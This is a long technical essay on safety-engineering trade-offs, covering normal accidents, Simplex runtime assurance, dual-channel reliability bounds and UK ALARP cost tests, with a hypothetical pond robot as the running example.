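The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have both *interactive complexity*, meaning that failures can combine in ways nobody expected, and *tight coupling*, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow thought extra safety devices could make such systems worse by adding possible interactions. Five devices form 10 pairs and twenty form 190, and an engineer who assesses each device separately doesn't examine any of these pairs.

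In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found support for Perrow in the history of American nuclear weapons. One case concerns the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying nearby so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack or just a communications failure. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but one could have looked like the attack that the bomber was there to confirm or rule out.

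In a 2004 article, Sagan described three ways backups can backfire. A backup can cause an accident that disables the other safeguards. People can become less careful because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. And managers can run a system harder because it seems safer. The first Yakima accident resembles the second problem, since the added devices made the staff less suspicious of the machine.

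A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, was more hopeful. They studied organisations that did dangerous, complicated work with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, several people monitor each landing, and even a junior sailor can halt flight operations. The group regarded overlapping checks as one reason for the good record. Perrow had argued that tight coupling requires central control while complexity requires local discretion, and that no organisation can provide both. The group found that carriers switch between them, following rank in routine work and expertise when the pressure rises.

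Sagan objected that a good record can hide many near misses. The Berkeley group also chose its cases because they were successful, so its research can't show how many organisations did the same things and still had accidents. Perrow's theory, on the other hand, is hard to refute, because a complex system without an accident may just not have had one yet. Neither side has shown how often an extra safeguard does more harm than good.

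Perrow's argument is a reason to have fewer measures rather than simpler ones. The plates at Fermi 1 were very simple, yet one of them blocked the coolant. A pond robot with a bumper, whiskers, a stop button and an alarm has four simple measures, but six pairs to check for interactions. The earlier comparison estimated the harm from each option on its own, so the site should also estimate the harm from the whole set.

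### When a crude measure is too crude

The main theoretical argument against simple measures comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His *law of requisite variety*, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), limits what a controller with few responses can achieve. If there are D kinds of disturbance and R possible responses, and no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, there must be at least D/R different outcomes.

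If a controller has 3 responses to 12 disturbances, there must be at least 4 outcomes. If only one outcome is safe, each response can produce it for at most one disturbance. The controller can therefore handle at most 3 of the 12 disturbances, which is 25% coverage if all are equally common.

ONR's guide uses a seat-belt buckle to explain fail-safe design, but the example also illustrates a measure with too little variety. A buckle that jams shut is safe in a collision but dangerous if the car then catches fire, so no fixed position is right for both. Avoiding collisions in the air is even harder, because an aircraft can't simply stop, and two aircraft that both climb may still collide.

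But Ashby's limit applies only if different disturbances need different responses. The whiskers cut the power for a wall, a pipe or a fuel rack, and that response works for all three. Sometimes a crude measure covers more cases than a complex one. AECL's eventual corrections to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse above a safe level. The software corrections dealt with one fault at a time, but the circuit could protect a patient from software faults that nobody had discovered, because it responded to the dangerous beam whatever the cause.

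So requisite variety is a good reason to check how much a simple measure covers, but not to mark the measure down again once the site has estimated that coverage.

A crude measure can also look simple because it leaves the difficult part to somebody else. After the Tyler accidents, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the key that moved the cursor up and to tape its contacts open. This very simple measure prevented overdoses triggered by using that key, but an operator who mistyped one item then had to reset the machine and enter the whole prescription again, with new opportunities for error. The US Food and Drug Administration complained that the letter didn't explain why hospitals should disable the key.

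Wassyng and colleagues' conservation of complexity would predict this, if the operator's job is part of the problem. ONR accepts that software is probably the simpler choice for an inherently complex task, but thinks very few nuclear protection functions are that complex. To compare options fairly, a site has to include the work each one leaves to operators and procedures, which for the whiskers includes retrieving a stranded robot.

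### Breaking the tie

The site whose two options both came out at 0.0080 collisions a year should add the missing risks to both calculations rather than give the whiskers extra credit for simplicity. Given the doubts assumed earlier about how well the tests represent the pond, the whiskers leave about 0.009 collisions a year and the rule-based system about 0.018, so the whiskers are the better choice and the rule-based system no longer meets the target. The better choice could change if the site had stronger evidence that its tests were realistic, or if the whiskers interacted badly with other equipment.

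Often nobody can estimate, even roughly, the risks from undiscovered faults and future maintenance problems. Simplicity is then a sensible way to choose between options that are otherwise close, because the simpler one is likely to have fewer of both. But it shouldn't outweigh a large, well-supported difference in residual risk. In the pond full of loose cables, for example, the whiskers would be inadequate whatever allowance was made for hidden faults in the other system.

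## Combining a simple measure with a complex one

A site may be able to use both a simple measure and a complex one. Sha, whose reliability formula appeared in the previous section, proposed letting a complex controller run the system and having a simple, verified one take over near the edge of the safe region. This is called the *Simplex architecture*, though many engineers now use the broader term *runtime assurance*. The pattern has spread to flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work. The pond robot's rule-based system already works a little like this, because its designers suggested the whiskers' complete stop as the default when an evasive turn comes too late.

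### The monitor, the switch and the fallback

A Simplex system needs a monitor that measures how close the system is to danger, a condition for switching, and a fallback controller. The fallback doesn't have to do the complex controller's job, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to the design. For example, a learned controller might fly a drone through a forest while the fallback can only make it hover.

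In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a small example in which a motorised arm balances a pendulum upright. The complex controller was a neural network with 769 parameters. The fallback was a textbook controller that multiplies four measurements (two angles and two speeds) by fixed numbers and adds the results.

The fallback can only rescue the pendulum if it hasn't already tipped too far. Nesti and colleagues therefore estimated the set of states from which the fallback can recover, and described it by the inequality

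xᵀPx < 1,

where x is the list of four measurements and P is a fixed matrix. The left-hand side is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and rises to 1 at the edge of the set, so the monitor only has to calculate one number. At 1, the fallback takes over. The network gets control back only when the number has dropped below 0.1, which stops the two controllers from swapping rapidly. In a test, a hard push sent the pendulum towards the edge under the network's control, and the fallback brought it back.

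The switching condition doesn't depend on the network, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the safety argument, which covers only the monitor, the switch and the fallback. This is the main advantage for a site that can't verify its best controller.

A sudden switch can be disruptive, so some newer designs blend the two commands instead. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, did this on a modified F-16 fighter:

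command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the margin left before the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, can no longer keep the aircraft within its limits. β sets how sharply the system intervenes. With β = 1, the backup has 5% of the control when h is 3, half when h is 0.7, and all of it when h is 0.

In September 2024 the system completed 14 tests over five flights, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. It kept the aircraft between its altitude floor and ceiling, but the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight delay. To allow for this, a site would have to set the limit slightly short of the point of real danger. The tests had the system supervising a human pilot, so they don't show how well it would handle a learned controller's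 mistakes.

### How each part can fail

A monitor can miss danger if its model of the safe region is wrong. Nesti and colleagues tested for this by simulating states along the edge of their region, with the pendulum's properties varied by 5%, and the fallback recovered from all of them. They acknowledge that sampling can't guarantee that it always will. Their monitor also checked only the present state, so one bad command from the network could in principle push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Predicting one step ahead would prevent this, but they left the prediction out because timing was tight and the problem never occurred in their experiments. That seems fine for a laboratory pendulum, but a safety case would need either the prediction or a proof that the margin is wide enough without it.

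A monitor can also act when it shouldn't. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an American Airlines Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and reset the data link. The rolls were real, and the reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its specification required, so proving its code correct would not have prevented the reset.

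Designers who try to prevent false alarms can end up disabling the switch to a backup. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in control could no longer send commands to move fuel between tanks. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

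Finally, the fallback must be able to bring the system to a safe state. A reactor can shut down and a pond robot can stop, but an airliner has to keep flying. Even stopping takes room, as Nesti and colleagues found with a small rover in a corridor. They set its forward safety zones by driving it at a wall at about 3 metres a second. They chose smaller zones at the sides because the corridor was only two metres wide and larger ones would have caused many needless stops. They considered the smaller zones sufficient partly because the neural network normally can't request more than 1 metre a second. But the design was meant to avoid trusting the network, and in a simulated cyber-attack they doubled its output to 2 metres a second. The rover still finished the course because the speed limits in the forward and side zones slowed it down. One successful run is weak evidence that the side zones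 are wide enough at that speed.

### The Uber test car

A site can also lose its fallback by switching it off so that the complex controller can operate. On 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

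Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed the system to wait a second before reacting to an emergency. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with its braking system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

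The manufacturer ran these simulations itself, and the safety board named the driver's inattention as the immediate cause, with Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Still, both obstacles to keeping the braking active were solvable. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on. A team that intends to combine two measures should plan for this kind of work from the start, because it may otherwise drop the older and better-tested one.

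### Why failures coincide

The appeal of a pair is that two modest measures might add up to an excellent one. If each has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01 and they fail independently, both fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands. But the general formula is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If B fails on half of the demands that defeat A, the probability that both fail is 0.005, 50 times higher than if they failed independently. If B is an identical copy of A with the same design fault, the probability is 0.01, and B adds nothing.

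In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million tests and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

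Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed more than once in 1,000 tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests. The shared failures involved versions from both universities, so they can't be explained by the students having had the same teachers.

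People who never speak to each other can still find the same part of a problem difficult, and some of the mistakes these programmers shared were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways, with an angle of 0 or of 180 degrees.

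In the published counts, a single version failed on an average of about 700 tests in a million, while both versions in a pair failed on about 13 in a million, averaged over all 351 possible pairs. A pair was therefore roughly 50 times better than one version. But independent failures would have given about 0.4 in a million, so multiplying the two pfds would have been too optimistic by a factor of more than 30. These factors may be very different elsewhere, because the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than this multiplication would predict, not that they are useless.

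Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many versions of a program now that language models make code easy to produce. Versions from one model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students, so someone would have to measure the overlap before claiming that they add much reliability.

### A bound for a very simple second channel

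Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply after all, provided that one channel is simple enough to have a real chance of containing no faults. They call such a channel "possibly perfect". Let *p*A be the pfd of the complex channel A, and let *p*B be the probability that the simple channel B has any fault at all that could make it fail on some demand. Either channel can make the system safe, so the system fails only if both do. And B can fail only if it has a fault. Therefore

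P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault)

= P(A fails, given that B has a fault) × P(B has a fault)

= *p*A × *p*B.

The last step works because having a fault is a permanent property of B. Learning that B has a fault somewhere reveals nothing about whether today's demand is hard, so the chance that A fails today is still *p*A. Two ordinary pfds can't be multiplied in this way, because learning that B had *failed* today would suggest that the demand was hard, which would make A more likely to fail too.

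The bound is cautious because it assumes a faulty B fails every time A does. A real fault might affect one demand in a million.

Assessors don't know *p*A and *p*B exactly, and their doubts about the two channels may have a common source. For instance, if A fails a test, they may wonder whether anyone understood the requirements, which would also make them doubt B. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with an allowance C, the probability of a problem that defeats both channels:

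P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × *p*A × *p*B.

Their example uses C = 10⁻⁵, *p*A = 10⁻³ and *p*B = 10⁻². The result is

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵,

or one failure in 50,000 demands. Supporting that figure by testing the pair would take about 230,000 demands without a failure, at 99% confidence. A pfd of 10⁻³ for channel A takes only 4,603, and the evidence for B comes mainly from analysis and proof.

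The calculation holds only if "perfect" means that B never fails in a way that matters for safety, which is more than matching its written specification, and if the channels share almost no equipment. It leaves out worn-out hardware, which needs its own estimate, and needless activations, which a second channel usually makes more frequent. The hardest assumption to defend is probably that C captures every doubt that applies to both channels. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later returned to this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, because an assessor's beliefs about the two channels are still not independent.

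Littlewood and Rushby also report an alternative that doesn't assume independent beliefs, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that *p*A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that *p*B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% sure that the pair's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. The claimed pfd is very low, but a 15% doubt is large for a nuclear plant.

### Two British reactors

Littlewood's interest in the problem came from Sizewell B, a nuclear power station whose protection system British assessors were examining in the early 1990s. The primary protection system was a computer with about 100,000 lines of code, much of which provided useful extras such as self-testing. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of faults. The secondary system did much less and was hard-wired, so it didn't depend on software.

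According to ONR, the two systems together had to achieve a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁷, typically 10⁻³ from the primary system multiplied by 10⁻⁴ from the secondary. The simpler secondary system was therefore credited with a pfd ten times lower than that of the sophisticated primary. The justification for multiplying the two figures relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

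The later analysis suggests that 10⁻⁷ is an ambitious target. If the probability that the secondary system has any design fault is 10⁻⁴, adding Littlewood and Rushby's allowance of 10⁻⁵ for common problems brings the total to just over 10⁻⁵, about a hundred times the required figure. They thought assessors could plausibly put the allowance as low as 10⁻⁷, but even then the total would be 2 × 10⁻⁷. At this level, the total depends almost entirely on what the two systems have in common, and making either one more reliable hardly helps.

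The same issue came up with the EPR, a reactor that the French companies EDF and Areva wanted to build in Britain. In 2009 British inspectors objected to its computerised controls, and that November the British, Finnish and French regulators said in a joint statement that they were concerned about the systems for running the plant and the systems for protecting it. These had too many complicated connections, so one failure might affect both. In response, the designers added a non-computerised backup safety system to the British version and restricted communication between the existing systems. British regulators accepted the design in December 2012, and it is the basis for Hinkley Point C.

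ONR does not credit any single computer-based system with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴. A function that needed 10⁻⁷, as at Sizewell B, would therefore need a backup to provide the remaining factor of 1,000. ONR currently expects that backup to be a simple hardware system, because it regards it as an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems fail independently. An operator may propose two different computer systems as a special case, but must examine everything that could defeat both.

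The EPR's backup added equipment to a design that regulators already considered too complex. Adding it makes sense only because the backup is separate from the rest of the design. Wassyng and colleagues argue that splitting a program into modules shifts complexity into the connections between them, while full separation leaves hardly any connections. They also noted in 2012 that manufacturers were pressing to relax the separation of safety and control systems.

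### Learned controllers and the standards for them

Runtime assurance is attractive for neural networks because it doesn't require anyone to verify the network. The results so far are encouraging but uneven. *Aero-VPA* (2026) tested a learned drone controller on a set of missions with and without a "shield" of safety rules. On one mission, the controller succeeded in 7 of 36 runs without the shield and 20 of 36 with it. In a repeat, it succeeded in 6 of 36 without the shield and 19 of 36 with it. This is a large improvement, but nearly half the shielded runs still failed. The shield also wasn't a very simple measure, since it had separate rules for backing off, altitude and out-of-date information, among others.

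The equipment around the fallback can also become complicated. Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the safety functions on the same chip, separated by a *hypervisor*, a program that divides one computer into isolated parts. The safe part used a small real-time operating system for the pendulum, but for the rover it needed a cut-down version of Linux and a robotics framework that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. They acknowledge that the architecture adds considerable complexity. A site that called the rover's fallback "simple" would have to include all of this software in the claim.

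Standards have been slow to accommodate AI in safety functions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the standard behind the SIL bands, advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The main international guidance since then is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify methods to fill the gaps. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient.

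The guidance separately grades how the AI is used, from making decisions within a safety function to having no effect on safety because engineers have isolated it. In a Simplex design, a neural network that steers a robot under a conventional monitor needs much less assurance than the same network would need as the monitor. TR 5469 describes such supervision, as well as switching to a conventional backup, but it sets no requirements because it is a technical report. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

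Aviation already has a rule of this kind for conventional software. Littlewood and Rushby cite aircraft guidelines under which a function that needs the highest assurance level, Level A, can combine a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor. For learned components, *GURU* lists recent guidance from European and American aviation regulators, which requires independent verification, and a joint industry standard still in development.

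### When a pair is worth having

In the pond with few cables, the whiskers alone leave about 0.0080 collisions a year, which is within the target of 0.01. Adding the rule-based system could prevent at most those collisions, and might prevent none. In the earlier example, the system makes up to 22 needless turns a year. If it makes all 22, and one in 11 sends the robot towards an obstacle that the system has missed, this adds two demands a year on the whiskers, as many as the system was meant to remove. A site might still want the rule-based system so that surveys finish without interruption.

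The pond full of loose cables is different because neither measure is adequate there. The whiskers leave about 0.044 collisions a year, and the rule-based system leaves 0.021 at its claimable pfd. Littlewood and Rushby's bound doesn't help, because the whiskers are known to miss thin cables. They certainly have a fault in the relevant sense, so *p*B is 1 and the bound is just the rule-based system's own figure. The outcome depends on how many of the rule-based system's misses the whiskers catch:

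| Share of the rule-based system's misses that the whiskers catch | Collisions a year | Within 0.01? |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, as independence would imply | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 53% | 0.0099 | Yes |
| None, because both miss the same cables | 0.021 | No |

The last row is quite possible, since a cable thin enough to slip between the whiskers may also be hard to see in murky water. But the two systems' failures can be far from independent, as long as the site can show that the whiskers catch slightly more than half of what the other system misses. Catching eight misses out of eight in realistic trials would show this at 99% confidence. At about one miss per 95 approaches, collecting eight would take roughly 760 approaches, and the trials would have to include plenty of thin cables.

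## Deciding between the options

Once a site has estimated the residual risk of each option, it can use one of two rules to choose between them. Under "the simplest adequate measure", it starts with the crudest option and works upwards, stopping at the first one that meets the requirement. British law works in the opposite direction. ONR expects the comparison to begin with the safest option, and the site should choose the safest one or combination that is reasonably practicable. Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, takes much the same approach. Under its *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022), an operator should show that it chose the lowest-risk option, or explain why a higher-risk one is ALARP.

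The rules give the same answer when the simplest option is also the safest, or when everything safer costs far too much. They give different answers when a reasonable sum would buy more safety than required. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) includes a worked example of the second case. An operator connecting a new undersea well to an existing platform 8 kilometres away has to decide whether to add a seabed valve that could shut off the pipeline in an emergency.

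The operator had to install the valve because flames from a leak could reach the lifeboats and a cost-benefit analysis showed that the valve was reasonably practicable. Without it, the connection would have raised the yearly risk to a worker on the platform from 30 to 34 in 100,000, still well below the usual limit of 100 in 100,000. Other North Sea operators had built similar connections both with and without a valve. On those grounds, an operator looking for the simplest adequate design would have left it out.

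### The cost test

An operator may refuse a safer option only if

extra cost > disproportion factor × harm avoided.

The harm avoided is the number of harmful events the option would prevent over its life, multiplied by the monetary value of each event. *ALARPing risk reduction measures* (Davy, Turner and Craig, 2019) describes how EDF Energy used a version of this formula to choose ways to reduce the risk of oil and chemical spills from its nuclear power stations. At one station, the team started with 46 possible improvements and kept 12 for closer study. Because the early cost estimates were rough, it kept any option that cost less than 1.5 times the justifiable amount. The best option for oil was an alarm in the drainage system, which would cost £50,000 and provide £124,000 of benefit.

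For the pond robot, all the figures are again invented. Suppose the site could show that the rule-based system has a pfd of 0.0001, which would take about 46,000 successful demands in a row at 99% confidence. The system would then leave 0.0012 collisions a year, compared with 0.0080 for the whiskers. That is 0.0068 fewer a year, or 0.136 fewer over a working life of 20 years. If each collision does £50,000 of harm and the disproportion factor is 3, the site can justify spending up to

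3 × 0.136 × £50,000 = £20,400

more than it would on the whiskers. If the rule-based system costs an extra £400,000, the site may refuse it.

Even £50,000 is probably a high estimate of the cost of a collision that gives someone a dose of 2 millisieverts. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the standard model assumes that each millisievert raises a person's chance of dying from cancer by about 0.005%, so this dose would raise it by 0.01%. Davy and colleagues put the usual value of preventing a death at about £2 million, which values the harm from the dose at about £200. The rest of the £50,000 would have to cover costs such as repairs and clean-up.

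The answer reverses at about £0.98 million of harm per collision, because 3 × 0.136 × £0.98 million is roughly £400,000. But the site would presumably require such serious collisions to be much rarer than once in 100 years. The whiskers might then fail the adequacy test, which would rule them out however much money they saved.

The formula also gives an upper limit on spending. Even a measure that prevented every collision would justify spending only about £24,000 more than the whiskers cost. The site can work this out before it asks anyone to design an expensive alternative.

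A cheaper improvement can still pass the test. Suppose the site could fit more whiskers, closer together, for an extra £5,000, so that fewer cables slip between them. If this raised the coverage from 0.998 to 0.9995, collisions would fall from 0.0080 to 0.0050 a year, or 0.06 fewer over 20 years. The site could justify spending 3 × 0.06 × £50,000 = £9,000, which is more than the extra whiskers cost, so it has to fit them. The plain whiskers are therefore not ALARP, even though they are the simplest adequate measure.

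### A procedure that uses both rules

A site can combine the two rules as follows:

1. Reject every option that the available evidence can't show to be adequate.
2. Start with the safest option left, after counting any harm that each option causes itself.
3. Replace it with a less safe option only if the extra safety is grossly disproportionate to its extra cost.
4. Repeat step 3 with the new choice until no remaining option can replace it.

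If the disproportion factor is the same throughout, there is a shortcut. Replacing an option is justified when it saves more money than the extra harm is worth after multiplying by the factor. The procedure therefore ends at the adequate option with the lowest total of

cost + disproportion factor × remaining harm.

Suppose the plain whiskers cost £10,000, and a supervisor with a stop button has a claimable pfd of 0.1. With a factor of 3, the totals are:

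| Option | Cost | Collisions a year | 3 × remaining harm over 20 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | £1,000 | 0.2 | – | Rejected: not adequate |
| Plain whiskers | £10,000 | 0.0080 | £24,000 | £34,000 |
| Closer whiskers | £15,000 | 0.0050 | £15,000 | £30,000 |
| Rule-based system, if its pfd could be shown | £410,000 | 0.0012 | £3,600 | £413,600 |

The set with the closer whiskers is the better choice. Simplicity doesn't get a separate column because its benefits are already counted. It makes both sets cheap and makes it possible to prove that they are adequate. It can still decide between options that are nearly equal.

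Elaborate safety measures can be less safe than they look because they can add risks of their own. The Taskforce describes a dispute over the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, whose designers wanted to build it in Britain with the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for such reactors. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre lift limit at Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. The alternatives included dual lifting systems and a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. According to the Taskforce, these were grossly disproportionate and some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable cost and delay. The government had set up the Taskforce to speed up nuclear projects, and its account gives no risk figures, so the inspectors' case may have been stronger than the account suggests. But step 2 would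 have ruled out any alternative that increased the risk before anyone considered its cost.

### Why the order of purchases matters

Buying the cheaper option first can leave a site with a less safe device than it would have chosen by comparing both at the start. If the site compares both sets of whiskers before buying either, the closer ones cost only £5,000 extra. If it fits the plain ones and reconsiders a year later, replacing them costs the full £15,000. With 19 years left, it could justify spending only about £8,500, so it could refuse the upgrade.

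Oil & Gas UK recognises that a complex measure may be reasonably practicable on its own but not after a simpler one has removed most of the risk. Its guidance suggests also considering how certain each measure's risk reduction is and whether the measure prevents the accident or only limits the damage. These factors are sensible, but it is simpler to compare all the options before buying any.

In a less obvious case, Davy and colleagues found that fitting the oil alarm would make one of the eight options for dealing with leaks of sodium hypochlorite grossly disproportionate, even though the alarm did nothing about those leaks. Sodium hypochlorite keeps the cooling water system free of marine growth. The alarm would lower the station's total risk, and the team used a disproportion factor that fell in whole-number steps as total risk fell. When the factor changes like this, the shortcut in the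 previous section doesn't work, and the site has to compare whole packages of measures.

### Where the disproportion factor comes from

The factors of 2 to 10 that John Locke suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry have no firm legal basis. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. ONR judges each case separately and uses the Sizewell evidence only as a starting point.

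A factor above 1 favours safety when the two sides are close. This seems fair, because the people who would be hurt are usually not the ones who save the money. It also gives some protection against an operator who underestimates the risk, though not much if the true risk is 100 times the estimate.

Some lawyers doubt that the law requires any such bias. The law firm Burges Salmon cites *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about hearing loss, in which a judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The Taskforce wanted to replace the test with a broader judgement of what is proportionate. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), this judgement would consider the hazard, the likelihood and scale of harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, relevant policy guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable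 activity. The barristers think the change could affect every high-hazard industry under the same act. But the UK government has promised only to define gross disproportion.

A factor of 1 would change the result for the pond robot. The closer whiskers prevent about £3,000 of harm, so the site could refuse to pay £5,000 for them, whereas a factor of 2 would require it to pay. The rule-based system fails with either factor, because at £50,000 per collision it would need a factor of about 59.

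The Taskforce also recommended treating risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to, which would bring the law closer to "simplest adequate". A site whose simplest option reached that level could then normally stop there. The government responded by asking an expert panel to define the terms first. The government expects to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to legislation, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). A site that starts designing now should check which test will apply when it makes its decision.

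### Why cost-benefit analysis isn't enough

ONR doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole of an ALARP argument, and for most decisions it doesn't expect one. The main argument should set out in words what more the site could do and why it shouldn't do it. An analysis can support the answer, but ONR won't let it justify an intolerable risk, poor engineering or a weaker alternative to relevant good practice.

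One reason for caution is that the operator chooses the inputs. Suppose fitting a guard extends a planned ten-day shutdown by one day, and each day costs £100,000 in lost profit. Only the extra £100,000 should count as a cost of the guard, but an operator who didn't want to fit it might count the whole £1.1 million. Operators also sometimes argue that they can't afford a measure. ONR and NOPSEMA both disregard this argument, because otherwise workers at a struggling company would be entitled to less protection.

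The analysis can also support removing a measure that already works. Suppose the closer whiskers wear out after 18 years and the site considers replacing them with plain ones. The extra protection over the remaining two years is worth about £900 after applying the factor, so by the formula the plain ones are the better choice if they are £5,000 cheaper. Engineers call this *reverse ALARP*, and both Oil & Gas UK and NOPSEMA reject it. Oil & Gas UK reasons that the original decision to install a measure established it as good practice, so the operator should repair or replace it.

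This rule could keep useless equipment in service forever, so Oil & Gas UK makes an exception when the hazard has gone. Its example is an unmanned platform that has lost some of its equipment and whose wells now produce more water and less gas. Some areas no longer contain anything that could feed a serious fire, so the operator can remove the water sprays there.

Uncertainty is probably the most important limitation. A sensitivity analysis supports rejecting the rule-based system. Its extra cost is about 20 times the justifiable amount, so no plausible change to a single input would reverse the result. The case for the closer whiskers is less certain. The site would no longer have to fit them if a collision did less than about £28,000 of harm, or if the robot had less than about 11 years to run. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) encourages nuclear sites to use order-of-magnitude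 estimates where these are good enough. Such estimates are good enough to reject the rule-based system, but deciding on the closer whiskers requires better figures.

If serious uncertainty remains, Oil & Gas UK recommends replacing doubtful figures with cautious ones. This can mean installing a measure whose cost appears grossly disproportionate, because nobody can show with enough certainty that the risk without it is ALARP. The closer whiskers also do better under cautious figures, since they would still meet the target with four demands a year, while the plain ones would fail at just over 2.5.

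### How weighted scoring can mislead

Many teams score each option against several criteria and add up the results. ONR's outline of good optioneering includes weighted criteria for safety and performance, and the method is useful for making people discuss the same things. But it can produce a bad choice if the team skips the earlier steps. Here are some invented scores out of 10 for the robot, again supposing that the rule-based system's pfd could be shown:

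| Criterion | Weight | Stop button | Plain whiskers | Rule-based system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 40% | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Simplicity | 20% | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Ease of maintenance | 20% | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Low cost | 20% | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **6.8** | **6.6** | **4.8** |

The stop button scores highest because its high marks for simplicity and low cost make up for its failure to meet the collision target. It would allow 0.2 collisions a year, twenty times the target.

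The table also counts simplicity at least twice, since the stop button is easy to maintain mainly because it is simple. If the team deletes "ease of maintenance" and redistributes its weight proportionally among the other criteria, the whiskers win 6.75 to 6.0. They would also win with the original criteria if the weight on safety rose from 40% to 45% and the others fell equally. Nobody could confidently defend 40% over 45%, so a team that sets the weights after seeing the scores can easily pick the winner.

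The team can avoid most of this by removing inadequate options before scoring and by leaving safety and cost to the cost test. Scores are then useful for comparing otherwise close options on things like ease of operation. The team should also check whether two criteria would reward the same feature.

Similar problems arise when two methods of risk assessment disagree. Oil & Gas UK now advises against weighting the two results to reach a decision, unlike in the previous edition of its guidance. The disagreement suggests that an assumption or some data may be wrong, and an average would hide the error.

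### Fitting something simple in the meantime

The best option may take years to build, so ONR suggests that a site can sometimes fit a quick, simple measure first. Suppose a site needs the rule-based system, which will take three years to develop and verify. Over those three years, it should expect six collisions if it runs the robot unprotected, or about 0.024 if it fits the whiskers.

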